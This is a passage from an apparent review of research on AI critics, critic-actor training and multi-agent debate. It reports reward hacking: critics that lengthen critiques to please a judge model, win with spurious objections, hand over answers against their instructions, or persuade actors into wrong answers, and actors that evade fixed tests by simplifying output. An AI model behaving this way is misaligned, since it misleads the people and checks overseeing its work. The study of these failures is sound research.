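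The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. Fewer right answers became wrong, but the critic wasn't much better at getting wrong ones fixed. The third made it too aggressive, so it got more wrong answers fixed but didn't do enough to keep right ones from becoming wrong. Each reward improved the critic's judgement of either right or wrong answers and worsened its judgement of the other kind.

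Some invented numbers show why this can happen. Take 100 answers, half of them right, and a critic that can't tell which. If it objects to all of them, the actor fixes 10 of the wrong answers and spoils 15 of the right ones. These are the total rewards:

| Reward | Object to everything | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 45 | 50 |
| Change in right answers | −5 | 0 |
| Extra credit for corrections | 17 | 10 |

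The first two rewards favour approving everything, and the third favours objecting to everything. The first two also always rank the options the same way, because the critique doesn't affect whether the original answer was right. The critic can avoid both extremes by learning which answers are wrong, then objecting to those and approving the rest.

Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for judging correctly whether the actor's answer is right, whatever the actor does next. The second rewards it when the actor's final answer is right, with a smaller reward for a correct judgement and a penalty for drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage. During the second stage, corrections became more common and corruptions less common.

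On MATH, a set of competition problems, the actor answered 36.9% of problems correctly by itself, 44.2% with a critic that had only learned from example critiques, and 48.6% with a critic trained in both stages. The critic's accuracy in judging whether answers were right rose from 66.5% to 82.8%. The actor's accuracy was 47.6% without the first stage of training and 45.9% without the second.

Improving a critic's judgement has limited benefits. Vasudev and colleagues found that an accurate predictor of failure could still disrupt agents, and they estimated that even perfect predictions would add only 4 to 8 points in their experiments. The actor in *Critique-RL* may also have been unusually responsive to critiques, because Xi and colleagues had already trained it to revise its answers faithfully in line with them. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to produce good critiques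 than about how to get an actor to use critiques it would otherwise discount.

GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, checked 600 critiques that had led from a wrong answer to a right one and found that 96.2% of them had judged the answer correctly. Rewarding the final result would also have credited the other 3.8%, or about 23 critiques, which had misjudged the answer.

### Handing over the answer

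A critic may raise the actor's success most reliably by doing the task itself. If the actor succeeds 70% of the time with good advice and 95% of the time with a complete solution to copy, the critic earns more reward by giving the solution. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they tried Caddie on step-by-step mathematics. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly supplied solutions for the actor to follow.

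In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the copying in software repair. The coding agent Qwen3-32B solved 8.8% of tasks with no critic. With Claude Opus 4.6 as critic, it solved 26.8% when the critiques gave only general guidance and 40.6% when they could include specific commands and code. In a sample of 50 tasks, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code from the critic in 23 cases when critiques were detailed and in one case when they were general.

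Copying raised the success rate by almost 14 points, so it isn't a failure if all that matters is solving the task. But the critic has in effect become the actor, and nothing checks its plan. When Claude listed several possible fixes without choosing one, the agent picked a wrong one and wrote a confidently incorrect repair. Copying also stops helping once the critic is weaker than the actor, which is likely if developers want a small, inexpensive critic.

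The first of two partial replies comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who trained small critics on examples that contained only general guidance. With these critics, one agent solved 13.8% of 500 tasks, compared with 12.6% when the critics were trained on detailed examples. Another agent solved 25.2%, compared with 24.6%. These differences are only six and three tasks, so the safer conclusion is that leaving out the details did no obvious harm.

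The other reply, from Polezhaev and colleagues, is to use tasks where the critic can't have the answer until the actor has looked something up. This stops the critic from supplying the answer early in a task, but not near the end. In one of their examples, the actor had already found the paper it was looking for, and the critic told it to return that exact title, although the critic's instructions were to advise without completing the task. The advice was right, and telling the actor to stop searching was useful. But a critic that can do this could also learn to dictate answers whenever it has enough information.

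### Pleasing the scorer

A critic trained against a judge model can earn reward by appealing to the judge's biases, which it has little opportunity to do when a program checks the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play both a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes against the solution. In early experiments the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments.

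Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic, but they acknowledge that the limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so a critic may still find tricks that a word limit doesn't prevent.

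TAISCORE could have the same problem. Its instructions tell the judge not to reward unnecessary length, and Kim and colleagues tested the judge by having Claude Opus 4.8 score the same 800 revisions. The two judges shared a top choice for 89.5% of the writing tasks, and when both preferred one of two critiques, they preferred the same one 77.9% of the time. But these critiques came from a model that hadn't yet trained on TAISCORE, so it couldn't yet have learned the judge's weaknesses. The blind comparison by people is more reassuring because it came after training. The best precaution is probably to repeat such comparisons during training and stop when the judge's scores keep rising but people's ratings don't.

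A stronger judge would be harder to fool, but it would also need a critic less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic reliably improved a judge's decisions only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a critic is most useful to a judge that knows less than the critic does, but such a judge is also less able to notice when the critic is misleading it.

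### Persuading when it is wrong

The hardest problem is that a critic can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that language models accepted a rebuttal more often when it contained more reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct. The models resisted more when their first answer was right, which suggests some judgement. But in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept its correct position in only 27.3% of cases after three rounds of misleading persuasion. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the result shows how much a critic could gain from rhetoric alone.

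Rewarding the final result gives some protection, since a critic gets no reward for persuading the actor to abandon a right answer. But a critic can still increase its average reward by becoming more persuasive. Suppose it makes 100 objections, 80 of them sound, and that accepting a sound objection fixes an answer while accepting a mistaken one spoils an answer. If the actor accepts half of each kind, 40 answers are fixed and 10 are spoiled, for a net gain of 30. If the critic learns a more forceful style and the actor accepts 90% of each kind, 72 are fixed and 18 are spoiled, for a net gain of 54. Training therefore favours the forceful style, even though the critic is no more accurate and now spoils almost twice as many answers.

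The harm appears when the same critic moves to harder tasks. If only 40 of its 100 objections are sound there, the old style would lead to a net loss of 10 right answers, and the forceful style to a net loss of 18. The overall success rate on the training tasks would not reveal this.

Xi and colleagues' first stage is the best available remedy on the critic's side, because it gives the critic no credit for persuading anyone. Tracking corruptions separately also helps a developer notice the problem. On the actor's side, *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model on scientific questions with feedback that randomly supports its answer, opposes it or is neutral. An ordinary reward for the final answer gives the same score to an actor that was wrong all along and one that gave up a right answer under criticism. *ReCrit* scores the two cases differently, so that the actor can learn to keep a right answer when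 challenged.

These remedies all require knowing which answers are right. For stories, strategies and other open-ended work, there is no good solution yet. If a critic wrongly convinces an actor that a good ending is weak, and the same argument convinces the judge, a revision that made the story worse could still score highly on TAISCORE for quality, adherence and improvement. A developer can mix in drafts that people have judged to be good and penalise the critic when it persuades the actor to make them worse, but this tests the critic only on work that people can still judge well.

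## Critics that fall behind the actor they criticise

Most of the critics in the previous section trained with an actor whose weights stayed fixed. If the actor is also learning, its mistakes change. A critic that doesn't change with them becomes stale, meaning its objections fit the mistakes the actor used to make.

Suppose a calendar agent's most common mistake is at first booking people who are on leave, and later getting time zones wrong. Its critic catches 80% of the leave mistakes and 10% of the time-zone mistakes. If 90 of the agent's first 100 mistakes concern leave and 10 concern time zones, the critic catches 73. When those proportions reverse, it catches 17 in every 100. Critic A in the earlier example wasn't stale, because it still caught the same share of the actor's mistakes as they became rarer.

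An actor is justified in giving little weight to a critic that has fallen behind it. If it keeps following that critic, it may do worse than it would with no critic.

### Training the critic and the actor together

*No More Stale Feedback*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, tries to keep the critic current with a method called ECHO. Each round of training works like this:

1. The actor attempts a task, and a scorer rates the attempt from 0 to 1.
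2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The actor attempts the task eight more times, each time with a different critique added to the original instructions.
4. The scorer rates the new attempts.
5. Training makes the actor's higher-scoring attempts more likely, and does the same for the critiques that led to the biggest improvements.

In ECHO, the actor and critic learn from the same batch, so the critic trains on the actor's current mistakes. Li and colleagues compared ECHO with ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic, and with a version of ECHO whose critic stayed frozen. The actors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that take several searches to answer (DeepSearch).

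| Actor and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| 4B, frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| 4B, ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| 7B, no critic | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| 7B, frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| 7B, ECHO | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

ECHO did best everywhere, and took 11% to 25% longer to train than the version with no critic. The frozen critic was worse than no critic on SciWorld with both the 4B and 7B models, and on ALFWorld with the 4B model only. The ALFWorld difference is small enough to be chance, but the SciWorld actors lost 9 to 11 points. The researchers guess that the actor relied too heavily on outdated critiques, which would mean that discounting did not cause the harm.

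ECHO's frozen-critic test doesn't isolate staleness. The critic starts from the same general-purpose model as the actor, so freezing it also prevents it from ever learning to criticise, and its advice may have been poor from the first round. A better test would freeze the critic halfway through training. The WebShop training curves are slight evidence of staleness, since the run with the frozen critic looked strong early on, then slowed and fell behind.

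In a cleaner comparison, Kim and colleagues trained three critics the same way, each with a different actor, and used each one to help train Qwen3-8B. Its writing score rose by 3.6 points with the critic trained for it, 2.8 points with one trained for a smaller Qwen model, and 2.3 points with one trained for a small Llama model. A critic trained for a weaker actor is a reasonable stand-in for one trained for an earlier version of the same actor. These results suggest that a poorly fitted critic loses some of its benefit, but not most of it. Alternating updates to the critic and actor added another 0.8 points.

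### How the mistakes and the critiques change

Li and colleagues also checked whether the actor's mistakes change during training. They ran early, middle and late checkpoints of the 4B actor on the same held-out tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and the researchers plotted the diagnoses on a map that places similar ones close together. On WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures formed tight clusters that moved substantially between stages. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, they were more scattered, and the stages partly overlapped because some errors persisted.

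This is decent evidence that mistakes change, but it is hard to reconcile with the frozen-critic results. The frozen critic did worse than no critic only on ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the failures overlapped more. The researchers suggest that stale advice does more damage in complicated environments. That may be right, but advice that was bad from the start would probably do more damage there too.

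With ECHO, the critiques became more precise, and the actor acted on more of them:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop: critiques acted on | 75% | 94% | 95% |
| WebShop: critiques that pinpoint an error | 13% | 23% | 42% |
| SciWorld: critiques acted on | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| SciWorld: critiques that pinpoint an error | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The researchers used Gemini to judge whether each new attempt resolved the issue in the critique, and they left out unclear cases. Some of those issues would have disappeared on a second try anyway, but a separate comparison suggests that the critiques helped. On WebShop late in training, a new attempt scored 7.5 points higher than the first with a critique, but only 0.2 points higher without one. Part of that advantage may come from the score, which the critic was given.

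So this actor did not learn to ignore its critic during training, and if anything it came to use the critic's feedback more. The figures cover only the critic that kept learning, so they don't show how an actor's use of feedback changes when its critic falls behind.

A fixed critic can also become easy to evade. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic proposes tests that might expose a bug in another model's output. When the critic stayed fixed, its tests became minor variations of earlier ones, and the other model evaded them by simplifying or shortening its output instead of correcting the bugs. That model levelled off at 92.1%, compared with 93.3% when the critic kept learning. The gap is small, but it shows that fewer objections don't always mean better work.

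Results with value estimators, which are critics that output a number, are mixed. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) found that an actor exploited any fixed critic within a few hundred updates, however good the critic was at the start. But in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a fixed critic kept ranking good answers above bad ones about equally well as long as the actor's training stayed healthy, although the best cut-off between a pass and a fail moved between 0.33 and 0.64. If critics that give written feedback behave similarly, some stale critics may still rank better work higher and mainly need a new threshold for when to object.

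### A reward for finding the last fault

As an actor improves, more of its drafts are nearly right, and the remaining faults are small and hard to find. ECHO encourages the critic to keep looking for them with this reward:

$$r = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}\right)$$

Here $s_0$ is the score before the revision and $s_1$ is the score after it. The critic's reward is 0.05 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15, but 0.29 for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. Its reward for a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is −0.29, so it is also penalised more when a revision makes good work worse than when it does the same to bad work.

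As in Caddie, training compares each critique's reward only with the rewards of other critiques of the same draft, and normally divides the difference by how much those rewards vary. Multiplying every reward for a good draft by six would therefore change nothing. The formula matters because it changes the relative rewards of critiques of the same draft.

Suppose a draft scores 0.80 and three critiques lead to revisions scoring 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. If the reward were only the rise in score, the middle critique would be exactly average, and training would neither encourage nor discourage it. ECHO's formula instead gives the three critiques rewards of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. This puts the middle critique below the average of 0.50 and the critique that removed the last fault further above average. If the draft had started at 0.10, the same rises in score would have left the middle critique almost exactly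 average under ECHO's formula.

When the researchers replaced the formula with the plain rise in score, the 4B actor lost 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on SciWorld, and the 7B actor lost 3.2 and 2.0. But the formula magnifies the scorer's errors near the top of the scale, where a small difference in score is most likely to be noise.

### Criticism the actor has absorbed

A critic can also lose influence because the actor has learned the critic's advice. If the calendar agent now checks who is on leave before it proposes a time, a reminder to do so changes nothing. Several methods from 2026 are designed to produce this effect, called absorption. They let an actor improve its work using a critique, then train it to work that way without the critique.

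*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small, fixed critic to train a larger actor. The actor answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor revises. The method, On-Policy Critique Distillation, keeps a critique only if the revised answer is right and the critique is relevant and useful. A copy of the actor that sees the critique then serves as a teacher, and training moves the actor's own predictions, made without the critique, closer to the teacher's.

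On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, training raised the actor's accuracy without a critique from 61.6% to 68.7%. Before training, the same model had reached 72.1% when it revised its answers using a small critic's comments. The actor therefore seems to have learned to make a good part of the critic's improvements on its own, although some of the gain to 72.1% probably came from having a second try.

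The results on graduate-level science questions were weaker. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training questions, then fell to 39.3% after ten. With only 121 test questions, the peak may be partly luck. Accuracy may also have fallen because the method keeps old critiques in its training set alongside new ones, so by the tenth pass the actor was still learning from comments on answers it might no longer give.

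*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from a problem with using a stronger model to teach a weaker one. In the usual method, the teacher's predictions show how it would continue the student's work. On problems it could usually solve, the teacher succeeded 82% of the time from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it took over late in a wrong solution, where it often followed the student's error. When the researchers asked it to list the errors instead, 73% to 81% of those it flagged were real, even in solutions it could rarely finish correctly.

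In the CriticOPD method, the teacher can see the correct answer when it criticises each wrong solution. The student keeps its work up to the last error, rewrites the rest with the critique's help, and trains on the rewrite with the critique removed. A student with 1.7 billion weights averaged 54.7% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.1% under the usual method.

The CriticOPD student improved where a critic would have helped it. It succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often than the student trained by the other method when continuing a wrong partial solution, and the two did equally well when continuing a correct one. The gain is small, but it comes from practice at fixing one's own errors, which Tsui found almost entirely missing from ordinary training data.

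### Telling absorption from discounting

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, train one model as both actor and critic. When a critique helps the actor succeed, the actor trains on the successful attempt with the critique deleted. Some steps make little sense without the critique, so each step counts in proportion to

$$w = \frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi(y \mid q, c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the actor produces the next piece of text, *y*, given only the task *q*. The denominator is the same probability when the actor also sees the critique *c*. If a critique raises the chance that a household agent opens the fridge from 20% to 80%, that step gets a weight of 0.25. A rise from 60% to 80% would give a weight of 0.75.

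The weight rose steadily during training, which Lin and colleagues interpret as absorption. But it would also rise if the actor were learning to ignore its critic, because a critique that changes nothing gives a weight of 1 whether the actor has already learned its content or ignores it.

The actor's success without a critic is better evidence that it learned something useful from the critiques. On ALFWorld, the 8B actor trained with critiques succeeded 90.5% of the time without receiving any at test time, compared with 82.5% for the same model trained without them. A retry with the critic's advice raised success to 95.0%. The advice may have contributed to that gain, but the comparison didn't include a retry without it.

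Two larger critics that had never trained with this actor did about as well, at 94.5% and 95.0%, although their critiques were roughly 9 and 16 times as long. This is some evidence that a critic doesn't have to train with its actor to stay useful. A strong general-purpose critic that never specialised in an actor's early mistakes can't get stuck on them.

The gap between an actor's success with and without feedback also indicates how much it can still learn from that feedback. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) measured this gap before training in six set-ups that gave Qwen3-8B different kinds of help with coding problems. The gap explained 95% of the variation in how much the model later improved. In the set-up whose training the paper plotted, the model without help gradually caught up with the model that had it.

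A gap can close from either side. If success without the critic rises to meet success with it, the actor has absorbed the criticism. If success with the critic falls to meet success without it, the critic has lost its effect and the actor has gained nothing. Testing the actor with a fresh critic, one that is good at finding the actor's current mistakes, then separates staleness from discounting. These invented figures show the share of tasks an actor gets right:

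| | No critic | Usual critic | Fresh critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Later, after absorption | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| Later, with a stale critic | 42% | 43% | 60% |
| Later, with an actor that discounts criticism | 42% | 43% | 43% |

The fresh critic's messages should carry the usual critic's label, because the actor may have learned to distrust that source specifically. An actor that accepts the criticism but can't make the repairs could also produce the result in the last row, so a developer would need to check whether it can make them when instructed to.

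*HarnessRL* (2026) automates a related diagnosis for the criteria used to grade an actor. When a criterion no longer distinguishes between the actor's answers to a task, the system checks past attempts to see whether the actor can produce the desired property at all and whether it has already mastered the task. It also tests proposed changes on the current actor before accepting them, which would be a sensible rule for updating a critic.

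### When a critic's falling influence is a success

A critic's falling influence is a good sign if the actor makes fewer mistakes on its own and still responds to sound objections. An actor can meet the first condition and fail the second. Once it has learned the critic's usual advice, most of the objections it receives are redundant or wrong, so ignoring them does little harm. It may then ignore the rare objection that matters, and this would hardly change its average success.

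A developer can test for this by planting faults that the actor seldom makes and sending it correct objections to them. Keeping some of these cases in training would also give the actor a continuing reason to heed the critic's objections, making the babbling equilibrium less likely.

Training can teach the calendar agent to check for leave, but not who will be on leave next Friday. If a critic's job is to look up current information the actor doesn't have, a fall in the critic's influence on the actor is a warning sign, however well the actor has been trained.

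Bad criticism also does more harm once an actor has been trained on it, because the actor can reject a false objection in a message but not one built into its behaviour, so filtering critiques is important. Jin and colleagues gave an untrained actor four attempts at each science question, and it got at least one right 75% of the time. This fell to 68% when the actor revised using a critique that had already spoiled a right answer, and rose to 80% when it used one that had already corrected a wrong answer.

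### One scorer for both models

All these tests need a reliable measure of success. In ECHO, the critic and the actor learn from the same scorer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that both can pick up its errors. The critic's prompt makes this more likely by instructing the critic to treat the official score as "absolutely correct" and to return "none" when an attempt gets full marks.

WebShop's scorer checks whether a purchase matches the requested type of product, features, options and price. Suppose an agent learns to buy the cheapest match, which is often an item the customer can't return. The purchase gets full marks, so the critic has to approve it. The critic would soon find little to flag, and the agent would do as well without it as with it, just as it does after absorption. To notice the problem, a developer would need people to check a sample of purchases, including some with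 full marks, since the critic never flags those.

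## Debate among AI agents and the pull towards agreement

A developer can have several agents criticise one another instead of relying on one appointed critic. In a multi-agent debate, each agent first answers a question alone. It then reads the other agents' answers, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote or a separate judge decides the group's answer.

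Suppose three agents are asked why a shop's website has become slow. Two blame an overloaded database and propose a bigger server. The third blames large images and proposes shrinking them. The third agent might convince the others by pointing out that the slowdown began the day someone uploaded new photographs, or it might adopt their view because it is outnumbered. The agents end up agreeing either way, but the plan improves only in the first case.

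### Objectors, rival plans and unstated assumptions

Assigning one agent to object resembles devil's advocacy, while having agents defend competing answers is closer to dialectical inquiry. Quanta Magazine describes a debate of the second kind by a team at Anthropic. Two models read excerpts from a science fiction story, and each defended its own answer to a question about it. Less expert models then judged who was right. They chose correctly 76% of the time when the team had trained the debaters to be persuasive, and 54% of the time with no debate. These judges had no answer of their own to defend, so the result is weak evidence about whether an actor would give up its plan.

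Some systems borrow from both procedures. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which evaluates startups for investors, writes arguments for and against investing, has a devil's advocate attack each argument, and scores how convincing the argument is. The method in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) follows Hegel more closely. A model answers a question, a second copy contradicts it, and the first copy tries to reconcile the two answers.

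AI debate only loosely resembles dialectical inquiry. Mason designed dialectical inquiry to expose the assumptions behind a plan, but most AI debates never require agents to state theirs. In the website example, the server plan assumes that pages are slow when they query the database, and the other plan assumes that they are slow when they contain large images. Once the agents state both assumptions, an obvious test is to load a page without images. Agents that only exchange answers and supporting arguments may never think of this test.

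One exception is a strategy in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), which tells each agent to name a key claim or assumption in its own reasoning and to propose a check on one in another agent's reasoning. But agents in most debates can still change sides at any time, so the opposition can disappear after one round. In dialectical inquiry, by contrast, half the group has to keep defending the counterplan until the other half has dealt with it.

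### Giving in to the majority

An agent conforms when it drops its answer because other agents hold a different one. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) found that models often changed correct answers to wrong ones after reading other agents' reasoning. Accuracy could fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

Counting changed answers exaggerates conformity, though, because models also change their answers when someone simply asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the two. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with the peers' answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. That gave 5,200 cases, which include these:

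| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peer information | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Otherwise kept it, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers alone | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

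37% of the agents changed their answers without any influence from peers. Of the 3,277 that didn't, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer without seeing any reasons for it, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. The last row comes closest to persuasion by argument, and is the only one where agents lost more right answers than they gained.

Some of the apparent influence in these categories is chance, because each condition was a separate run, and on another benchmark GPT-4o gave different answers to identical prompts 22.4% of the time. Yielding to a majority can also be sensible, since a peer's answer is evidence. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer, wrong agents with at least one right peer switched to the right answer 33% of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time.

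Agents in a debate seldom reach the right answer when only a minority of their peers have it. In a controlled test, each agent saw the answers of four peers. It answered correctly 5.6% of the time when none of the peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A single correct peer therefore made little difference against three wrong ones, and a critic is in the same position when the rest of the group has already agreed on an answer.

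Having agents give reasons for their answers doesn't reliably stop other agents from adopting wrong ones. Hao and colleagues took cases in which GPT-4o seemed prone to abandon right answers, and had one peer give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it came without reasons, 78.2% when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, adopted the answer without reasons much less often, at 20.0%. Adding generic text lowered that rate to 11.8%, but adding a plausible false argument raised it to 37.2%.

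The researchers told agents to think for themselves in the fifth of cases where conformity was predicted to be highest. This reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers instead used the answer key to pick out agents that had started with the right answer, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points among those most at risk. Resisting the group helps only agents that are right, and a working system has no answer key to identify them.

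It may be safer to collect judgements before the agents talk. In *POIROT* (2026), Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues asked the agents in a failed system which part had caused the failure. When each agent reviewed the episode alone and voted privately, the group beat a single outside evaluator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents shared their reviews before voting, they tended to blame the same part, often the wrong one. Letting them question one another broke up the agreement but didn't restore the lost accuracy.

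A critic that stays in a long exchange may also drift towards agreement. *ProofCouncil* (2026), an agent for open mathematical problems, used one critic that remembered the conversation and another that started fresh. On one problem, the critic with memory accepted intermediate versions of a proof seven times. The fresh critic rejected all of them, and human referees later judged the submitted proof incomplete. This is only one problem, and a critic can also be too strict. On another problem, a critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees thought needed only minor revisions.

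### Disagreement that changes nothing

Agents can also debate without changing their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 questions about politics and society. Before each reply, the agent was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, but in only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every group, agents' final choices matched their initial ones in more than 92% of comparisons.

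The agents' support for their own reasoning sometimes weakened. After another agent pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but it hardly ever changed its choice. These were matters of opinion with no right answer, so holding firm wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the result is a warning against relying on a harsher prompt to strengthen a critic. The transcript will contain much more disagreement, as the records of a routine dissent office do, but the decisions may stay the same.

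### Choosing which peers an agent reads

Rather than tell agents to resist their peers, a developer can control whose answers they see. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *Group Perspective Matters* with a method called DEAR. After each round, it measures how similar each pair of agents is in both conclusions and reasoning, and averages the two into a score between 0 and 1. In a group of *V* agents, it then calculates

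$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the similarity between agents *i* and *j*, $b_{ij}$ is agent *i*'s estimated tendency to consult agent *j*, and $u_i$ is agent *i*'s uncertainty. With three agents, if the first has a similarity of 0.9 with the second and 0.3 with the third, its estimated tendencies to consult them are 0.21 and 0.07, and its uncertainty is 0.71.

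A small network takes these numbers for the whole group and determines, for every pair of agents, whether one will see the other's answer in the next round. A second network sets how random each agent's output will be. Reinforcement learning trains both networks based on whether the group's final answer is right, while the language models stay unchanged.

With three agents based on Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a majority vote. It used about a third as much text as ordinary debate. The networks had trained on just one of the four sets, so what they learned carried over to harder problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR scored 62.6% on mathematics and ordinary debate scored 49.3%, although that comparison didn't include a majority vote.

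Similarity doesn't show which agent is right, because two agents may agree after making the same mistake. The networks must have learned which patterns of agreement tend to precede a right answer. The answer key guided that learning, which may be why DEAR succeeded where the instruction to think independently failed. But the main results measure accuracy and cost, so they are only indirect evidence that agents conformed less. Removing the network that chooses peers hurt the results most, but controlling randomness also contributed to the gains.

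### The Catfish Agent

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, added a dissenter to groups of AI agents that diagnose patients. They call it the Catfish Agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them alive by making them move. They wanted to prevent "silent agreement", in which the agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. This happened 61% to 89% of the time when two existing systems were tested on two sets of difficult medical questions.

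A moderator agent first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced. In a basic case, the moderator makes a diagnosis and the Catfish Agent checks it for gaps. In an intermediate case, the Catfish Agent joins a group of specialists and has its own speciality. It speaks up when it finds contradictions, overlooked diagnoses or weak arguments in their discussion. The discussion ends if two interventions in a row produce no real disagreement. In an advanced case, the Catfish Agent moves between several teams and chooses which kind of expert to be, and the team members have to answer its challenges.

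The critic's tone depends on how readily the other agents agree. If they are starting to converge on thin evidence, it gently suggests that they consider more possibilities. If they reach a conclusion without strong support, it asks pointed questions. If they agree quickly and uncritically, it challenges them directly.

With o3-mini as the underlying model, the team of agents averaged 45.2% on nine sets of hard medical questions. o3-mini alone averaged 28.0%, and DeepSeek-R1, the best single model tested, 32.5%. But these comparisons are between a team that produces many messages and a model that answers once. With GPT-4o on the MedQA questions, the team scored 50% and the best of the other multi-step methods scored 48%. On another set, the team scored almost ten points lower than that method.

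Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the design on MedQA. The second column in this table covers all questions, and the last two cover only intermediate cases:

| Catfish Agent | Accuracy | Cases of silent agreement | Right answers when agents spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
| Joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
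| Does both, in a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Does both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

Accuracy rises as silence falls, which fits the view that silence was the problem and that anything that got the agents talking would have helped. The last column is some evidence that the full design did more than get agents talking, since agents that spoke were right more often with it than with no dissenter (55% against 38%). But the numbers are small, and the moderator sorted the cases differently each time, so the rows don't cover the same questions.

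Wang and colleagues' result shows that a group that barely talks can benefit from an agent that makes it talk, but not that the agent has to object. A fairer test of assigned dissent, which they didn't run, would include an agent that asks the others to respond to one another but never disagrees. If that agent raised accuracy just as much, the dissent would have been unnecessary.

The Catfish Agent may propose an answer, so it isn't a pure devil's advocate either. In one case, a team treating a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure was already considering the right change to her medication. The Catfish Agent, speaking as a kidney specialist, objected that this wouldn't control her blood pressure and recommended adding a different drug. The team adopted its suggestion, which was wrong. A later team returned to the right treatment, and the moderator chose it. Wang and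 colleagues present this as a success for the dissenter, but the later review deserves at least as much credit.

### The case for voting instead

Several agents can outperform one even if they never communicate, because a vote cancels out some of their mistakes. To find out how much debate adds to this, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks. The copies either voted immediately or debated first. These are the average accuracies, with every agent in the debates reading all the others:

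| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| A vote with no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate usually beat a single agent but not a plain vote, and more rounds made it worse. With Qwen, the whole gap between voting and debate came from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and two rounds of debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, both methods were right about 73% of the time. With Llama, the vote was still about 2.5 points ahead without the arithmetic benchmark.

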